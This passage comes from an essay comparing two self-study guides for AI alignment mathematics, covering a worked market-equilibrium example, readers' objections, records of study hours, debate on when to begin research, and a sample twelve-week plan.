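So A gets 1/(6λ) of x and B gets 1/(2λ). These add up to 1 only if λ = 2/3, so A gets 1/4 and B gets 3/4. The same calculation for y gives each trader 1/(2μ), so μ = 1 and each gets half. The planner has found the same division as the traders, and the multipliers, 2/3 and 1, are the market prices.

Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that this works for competitive economies in general. The equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of utilities, and a person's weight is greater the less they would gain from a little extra income. Goeree (2022), in *The Economy’s Potential*, works through a very similar economy with two consumers. With logarithmic utilities like these, each person's weight equals their income, so the weights here are 2/3 and 1. Because the weights depend on what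 people own, the result does not show that the market's division is fair.

The planner used weights taken from a known answer. To find them without that answer, we can give A an unknown weight a and B a weight of 1. The planner then assigns A goods worth a, while A's original unit of x is worth a/4 + 1/2. A can exactly afford those goods if a = a/4 + 1/2, so a = 2/3. This is a fixed point of the kind in Garrabrant's exercises. Starting with a = 1 and repeatedly replacing a with a/4 + 1/2 gives 0.75, 0.6875, 0.672 and so on, approaching 2/3. Negishi used a fixed point theorem to prove that suitable weights exist in the general case.

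Convex optimization comes first because the planner's problem is a convex one. Each trader gains less and less from more of a good, so if no small change can improve a division, it is the best one. The theory also provides the multipliers. Students who have taken Boyd's course only need to find the weights, while others would have to reinvent much of the course.

### Objections to the choice of subjects

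A commenter on the post argued that even applied mathematicians need real analysis (the rigorous theory behind calculus), abstract algebra and topology. Wentworth replied that he would skip these prerequisites, because the introductory courses spend a lot of time on dull material and later courses review the useful parts. The commenter answered that at most universities these are among the hardest undergraduate courses. Wentworth conceded that Harvey Mudd was unusual and suggested that students elsewhere go straight to graduate courses, though he again said this would not suit everyone.

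This is the opposite of Garrabrant's advice, which favours introductory classes. Another commenter defended abstract algebra for a handful of its ideas, such as defining symmetry by what stays the same under certain operations, and wished for a book that collected such ideas from many fields. Skipping analysis is also risky for anyone who hopes to join Dovetail, because its work uses measure theory, which builds on analysis. Wentworth's advice makes most sense for people who will choose their own problems.

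The same critic thought the guide's biggest omission was stochastic processes, the mathematics of random change over time. Wentworth had learned much of the subject through mathematical finance and thought the basics were straightforward for anyone good at linear algebra. The critic also wanted a serious course in logic. Wentworth thought the core concepts were important but found the full proofs "extremely tedious".

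Another reader noticed that the guide left out algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Wentworth had read the standard textbook, by Li and Vitányi, but forgot to list it. The book is worth adding for readers interested in world-models, because Solomonoff's ideal predictor depends on this theory.

Another commenter accepted the case for breadth but recommended studying one to three small topics in extreme depth, because the whole subject can suddenly look different. The commenter's example was the theory of formal grammars, which turned out to give good estimates of how easily attackers could exploit the software that reads a file format. People who only learn the basics may also learn to ignore details.

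Wentworth had answered a similar question under his earlier essay, writing that students should learn enough to recognise when a subject applies and can safely put off the rest until they need it. His own education didn't strictly follow this advice. He read three textbooks on linear algebra and took four courses in it and the closely related subject of linear systems, so he seems to have had both breadth and the kind of depth the commenter recommended.

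The guide also mentions dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which extend the two-trader calculation to many periods and uncertain events, though Wentworth says alignment researchers probably don't need them. A commenter noted that eminent economists, including Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz, are very sceptical of these models. Wentworth agreed that the versions in use are primitive, and complained that economists often assume fixed spending shares like those of A and B above. But he wanted the models for describing collections of agents, including a single person with several competing sets of preferences, and had little interest in forecasting economies.

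The disagreement over learning theory, which studies what a learner can achieve with limited data or computing time, is more serious. Wentworth said he knew of no practically useful result from the field, though he allowed that this might be his own ignorance. One counterexample is boosting, a widely used method of combining many weak predictors into a strong one, which Robert Schapire invented while answering a question in learning theory. The subject is also central to Kosoy's research programme, so anyone who wants to work with Kosoy has good reason to study it despite Wentworth's view.

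### How the two guides compare

Although their guides differ in length, Soares and Wentworth both assign the first four chapters of Jaynes, Pearl's work on probabilistic models, game theory and some machine learning. Both also tell readers to leave out what they don't need. They disagree about what else a researcher should know and what the knowledge is for. Readers who preferred the proof about the two FairBots to the market with two traders will probably be happier with the Research Guide.

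| | Research Guide | Study Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reach MIRI's open problems | Prepare for problems that existing methods can't solve |
| Logic | Textbooks with full proofs | Core concepts, with *Gödel, Escher, Bach* |
| Physics and biology | Neither | Both, for practice in modelling and evidence about agents |
| Pure mathematics | Set theory first; topology and category theory optional | Proof-writing, but no courses in analysis, algebra or topology |
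| Papers | A reading list for each research topic | No reading list |
| Stopping point | When the reader knows one topic well enough to try an open problem | No fixed point, since every subject adds something |
| Research interest | Decision theory, provability, trust in smarter successors | Abstraction, world-models, agents in biology and markets |

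## How long the study takes, and when to start research

The fullest record of how long this mathematics takes predates the Research Guide. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, Soares (2014) describes how he studied between 11 August and 12 December 2013 while working as a programmer at Google. In those 18 weeks he read a number of MIRI's papers and seven textbooks, five of which he finished. He estimates that he studied for slightly under 500 hours.

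He then went to a MIRI workshop. MIRI had invited him for two days, with the option of staying if things went well, and he stayed. He helped Benja Fallenstein find a result about tiling agents, which are agents that build successors they can trust. The year after, he wrote or co-wrote twelve papers.

Soares started with a good background. He had been two years ahead in mathematics at school, had degrees in computer science and economics, and had taken multivariable calculus and real analysis. He knew algorithms and discrete mathematics well and had dabbled in type theory and category theory. But he had never formally studied mathematical logic, which was most of what he needed.

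### What the hours looked like

Soares studied for 30 to 40 hours in most weeks, but only 5 to 15 hours a week in November because he was also writing a novel. On a normal weekday he studied for an hour and a half before work, half an hour at lunch and three or four hours in the evening. On weekend days he studied for 8 to 12 hours, on and off. He found most of this time by dropping side projects.

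His method was to read, do the exercises and write out the hard parts in his own words. If he couldn't solve an exercise, he left it for a while, then restated the problem and everything relevant to it. After that, he had either solved it or found a clear question to post online. He skipped exercises that looked tedious when he was sure he knew the material. He also reviewed books as he finished them and summarised two of MIRI's papers, which helped him notice what he had glossed over.

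The pace was hard on him. His performance at work fell from "exemplary" to "good", he lost a little weight, and he twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep. It helped that he lived with two close friends and had warned everyone that he would be tense. He thought someone could keep this up for much longer than he did, but he didn't intend to try.

*I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* describes a later MIRI retraining programme that paid people to study machine learning for three months, which is also about 500 hours at 40 hours a week. The logic will probably take longer for someone without a computer science degree than it took Soares. But Soares decided afterwards that two of his seven books had little to do with MIRI's research, so a better-chosen list could save some time.

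### The other records

Wentworth's list is a much bigger commitment. In the comments on the *Study Guide*, a reader who was quitting a job to study full-time asked how long it would take. Wentworth said most of it had taken him five to six years from high-school level, including four years of college. He doubted that anyone could save more than a year or two without much better study materials. The reader guessed people who set their own pace might go twice as fast. Wentworth found that plausible, but not for most people. He warned that it could also take a lot longer, since he had covered far more material in college than nearly everyone he knew.

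He didn't count hours. If a student works 30 hours a week for 40 weeks a year, five years come to 6,000 hours, or twelve times Soares's total. This is only a rough guess, but it gives an idea of the scale:

| Study per week | 500 hours, as Soares spent | 6,000 hours, a guess for most of the Study Guide |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 50 weeks | 11½ years |
| 20 hours | 25 weeks | Nearly 6 years |
| 35 hours | 14 weeks | 3¼ years |

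Alex Turner, then a doctoral student in computer science, began working through the Research Guide in early 2018. He writes in the index to his posts that he "didn't remember much formal math or computer science" at the time. In *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*, Turner (2021) says that he read and reviewed about one textbook a month in those months. His reviews, collected in *Becoming Stronger*, start with Halmos and go on to analysis, topology and functional analysis.

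He soon became fluent at reading and writing proofs, but he thinks about 95% of the content never stuck, even though he did dozens of exercises. In early 2020 an interviewer gave him an integral from high-school calculus, and he couldn't do it, although he had revised calculus the previous spring. He failed the interview and went back to studying algebraic topology.

His remedy was spaced repetition, in which a flashcard program shows each card again after longer and longer gaps. With about 900 cards, this took him half an hour a day. He also stopped finishing books, studied several subjects at once and began with easier texts. He thinks this approach might have doubled what he got from his studies, so the number of books someone has read is not a reliable measure of how much they can still use a year later.

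Two other readers left less detailed records. Udell (2022), in *Math Upskilling Notes*, drew on both guides and posted notes on three books: Halmos, Jaynes and Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*. Another reader came back to the *Study Guide* after four years and realised it described what they had studied. They wrote that they had enjoyed it and found the mathematics very useful for modelling the world, but did not yet know whether it would help to improve the world.

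These accounts are all self-reported, and the most detailed ones come from people who went on to careers in alignment. People who gave up after six months have little reason to post their hours. The typical reader probably takes longer than these records suggest and gets less out of the study.

### The case for starting on problems first

Thomas Kwa, who had spent about a year preparing for alignment work, made the most direct criticism of the Study Guide in an answer to the LessWrong question *Build knowledge base first or backchain*. Kwa wrote that going through Wentworth's list "seems like too much background before contact with the problem".

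Suppose a researcher wants to build an agent that reliably has some desirable trait, such as conservatism. Before proving anything, they have to decide which trait they want, find a definition that captures it, and judge whether to keep the idea. Kwa calls this philosophy. Textbooks on probability, dynamical systems and economics may suggest ideas, but they don't give practice in making these decisions. A student who has only read textbooks will probably prove useless theorems. Kwa accepts that in a preparadigmatic field people may have to learn every subject that might help. But it seems perverse to do this before looking at the subproblems others have isolated, since some progress on those would greatly narrow the list of subjects to learn.

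Kwa would instead learn the obvious prerequisites (linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms), pick up everything else as needed, and quickly get into a routine of posing and solving small problems. For conceptual research, Kwa also recommends first learning how to do research, for example by doing half a PhD or working with someone experienced. This training could easily take longer than Soares's 18 weeks.

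Turner's experience is good evidence for Kwa's view. In January 2018 he believed he would have to study for years before he was worthy of working on AI safety. Then he saw an internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which required a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. As he recounts in *Swimming Upstream*, he had not yet read any results in the field. He opened a 29-page survey of open problems, chose the one that interested him most, and had an idea after about twenty minutes. He tried hard to refute it, ran experiments that supported it, and got the internship.

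Turner also read his first papers early. While still finishing Halmos, he worked through a proof of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same things, such as resources. He posted his explanation so that others could criticise it, and the topic later became a large part of his research.

At the end of his PhD in 2022, Turner listed "catching up" with other researchers among his mistakes. He had studied analysis, geometry and topology partly out of curiosity and partly because he felt he owed it to the field to know as much as people like Yudkowsky and Buck Shlegeris. Following a list of prerequisites had also given him an obvious next step, when the real difficulty was that no next step was obvious. He was still proud of the mathematics he had learned.

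Shlegeris replied, with some regret, that he loved science and often used it for analogies, but guessed that an hour of applied mathematics or computer science would have been worth more to him than an hour of science. He added that Soares had learned a lot of physics and didn't think it had helped his research much. Shlegeris still advised people who find science more fun to spend some of their time on it, because people learn faster when they enjoy themselves. His reply counts against studying the physics and biology in the Study Guide, at least for anyone who would do so out of duty, though Wentworth traces many of his own ideas to those subjects.

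### The case for learning the basics first

In another answer to the same question, a user called CharlesRW defends learning the fundamentals in their own right. People who learn a tool in the middle of a problem see it first in an odd case, and may then fail to recognise it elsewhere. They are also impatient to get back to the problem, so they learn the tool badly. Studying a subject in order shows how one idea led to the next, which is useful to someone who hopes to add another. The danger is that students see only textbook examples, so CharlesRW suggests playing with the material and keeping an important problem in mind.

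CharlesRW and Kwa both advise learning linear algebra and probability properly and leaving most other topics until they are needed. Soares and Wentworth disagree with little of this, since both tell readers to skip freely, and Wentworth wants them to try every new tool on a hard problem. The criticism applies mainly to people who use the lists as syllabuses. That is an easy mistake to make with the Study Guide, because someone could follow it for years without meeting an open problem in agent foundations.

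Wentworth supplied much of what was missing soon afterwards in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), which MIRI later recommended to its readers. He says the most common mistake among newcomers is probably having no idea what the main obstacles to alignment are or how their work would address them. He tells them to begin by asking what the most important problems in the field are and how they are going to solve them.

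The post is mostly for people who already have the technical skills, which Wentworth thinks probably means a graduate-level education, with or without the degree. He knows a few people who think less than a full undergraduate education can be enough. He says nobody knows the right combination of subjects, so people with a broad technical background should "take a stab at the problem and see how it goes". He suggests students try a summer project, partly to find out which tools they need.

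Wentworth took about a year to get started. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things, and got his first grant in late 2019. He guessed that someone with his background who knew from the outset what they wanted to do would need only a few months. His estimate doesn't count the years of study he had already done, and he made it when the main funder was complaining of too few good projects.

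### How much technical skill is enough

Three years later, Wentworth put more weight on skill. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends months on a hard problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another kind of work. Bob chooses an easier problem, produces something, and keeps his funding. Wentworth argues that, over time, the field fills up with people like Bob.

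Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can make progress on the hard problems. He thinks they need roughly the ability and knowledge of a "physics postdoc", though he himself has only an undergraduate degree. After trying to train people, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

Wentworth offers little evidence beyond his impressions of the people he has met, and commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* challenged several of his claims. He blamed student clubs for bringing in too many ordinary undergraduates. One commenter replied with figures from MATS, a large mentoring programme for alignment researchers, showing that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates and about half were working professionals. Another argued that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most of them must be wrong, and a researcher who refuses to give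 up may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a hopeless method. The commenter thought this had done as much damage as streetlighting.

One comment came from a physics PhD student who studied field theory and had often taken on projects before learning the background. Wentworth wanted people like this, but the student had no research ideas and hoped to assist someone who did. One person suggested thinking about minds from scratch, using the tools of physics, and studying the existing field as if its members were aliens. Others recommended a fellowship. Technical skill probably does help people make progress once they have a question, but this student had the skill and still lacked a question, as we'd expect from Kwa's argument.

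TsviBT (2025), in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, goes further than Kwa. After about a decade of work on the problem, TsviBT recommends reading little beyond some of Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing, arguing that nobody has yet written down the right questions. TsviBT advises beginners to invent complete proposals for a safe AI and then work out why each one must fail, perhaps five or ten times as often as they otherwise would, and warns that people who discuss only tidy mathematical or empirical matters will be "stumbling around hopelessly under the streetlight". Wentworth also warns against streetlighting but prescribes years of technical study, and neither can cite a solved problem as evidence for their approach.

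### What changes when AI can do the mathematics

In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good, but could help people get unstuck if they otherwise knew what they were doing (quoted in Willison, 2025). By 2026 the organisers of the AFFINE seminar judged AI models very good at well-specified technical mathematics, and Demski was making steady progress with Claude.

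New proofs can still be hard for people to follow. In a recent talk abstract posted on Aaronson's blog, the speaker says the written version of a new proof in complexity theory is not especially readable for human mathematicians, and offers a "mental map" instead.

What AI's progress in mathematics means for students is a matter of inference, but three changes seem likely.

First, long practice in finding proofs is less useful than it was, but knowing exactly what a theorem claims is at least as useful. In the FairBot example, an AI could probably now find the five-step argument from a description of the two programs. But somebody still had to think of a program that acts on proofs about its opponent, and ask whether this was a good model of cooperation. Computer-checked proofs don't remove that task, because the computer checks only that the theorem follows, not whether it is the right theorem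 to prove.

Second, the argument for breadth is weaker. Wentworth wanted students to know many fields so that they could recognise a nullspace in a card game. An AI that knows all those fields can suggest the nullspace. Students still need enough breadth to understand the suggestion and tell whether it fits, but that takes less study than learning to think of it themselves.

Third, Kwa's objection is stronger. If machines can supply the proofs, choosing what to formalise becomes a larger share of the work left to people, and neither guide teaches it directly. That choice may also be harder to hand over to machines, because a correct proof can have no bearing on whether an AI is safe. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith is especially concerned that difficulty evaluating alignment research could prevent people from automating it safely.

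TsviBT compares alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece, and most agent foundations research to the early mathematics that eventually led to calculus. In this view, such research is healthy and relevant but takes "a really really long time", so TsviBT considers it more important to stop research that makes AI more capable. Anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years has little reason to begin a six-year course of study, but a three-month course risks much less time.

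### A sample plan

The following plan is an untested illustration for someone who knows calculus and can write a short proof. It takes 10 hours a week for 12 weeks, and the total of 120 hours is about a quarter of Soares's. Half the time is for reading and half is for problems.

| Weeks | Read | Work on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | *Embedded Agency* | Choose one question, write a page on what would count as an answer, then propose an answer and try to break it |
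| 3–5 | Jaynes, chapters 1 and 2 | Predict a string of bits |
| 6–9 | Garrabrant's diagonal exercises, with *Computability and Logic* for reference | Play FairBot against a contrary program |
| 10–12 | One paper on the question from week 1 | Rewrite the page, post it and ask for criticism |

For the first problem, suppose the environment produces all 0s, all 1s, repeating 01 or repeating 0011, with starting probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the first bit is 0, the second is 0 with probability 5/6. The next step is to add an environment that always produces the opposite of whatever the agent predicts, and to say what a good prediction would then be. This is a small version of the trouble with Solomonoff's agent.

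For the second, the contrary program cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects. If PA is consistent, it can't prove that FairBot defects, which is also why PrudentBot needed a stronger system. So the contrary program defects. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot finds no proof that the contrary program cooperates, so it defects too.

Readers who prefer the Study Guide could spend weeks 6 to 9 on Boyd's lectures instead and add a third trader to the two-trader market. Either way, a few flashcards after each session should prevent some of the forgetting that Turner describes.

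People who are preparing too much tend to finish one book and open the next without trying a problem in between. They can't say which question the next chapter would help with, or they are reading it because somebody they admire has read it. Garrabrant warned against spending two years this way. They can fix this by taking a week off from reading to work on the page from week 1, however bad it is.

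Signs that someone has prepared too little include being unable to follow the statement of the main theorem in a paper on their chosen question, or to tell whether an AI's proof is valid. Another sign is that their attempts to make an idea precise all fail at the same place. They are then usually missing one particular tool, which they can often learn by reading a chapter or two.
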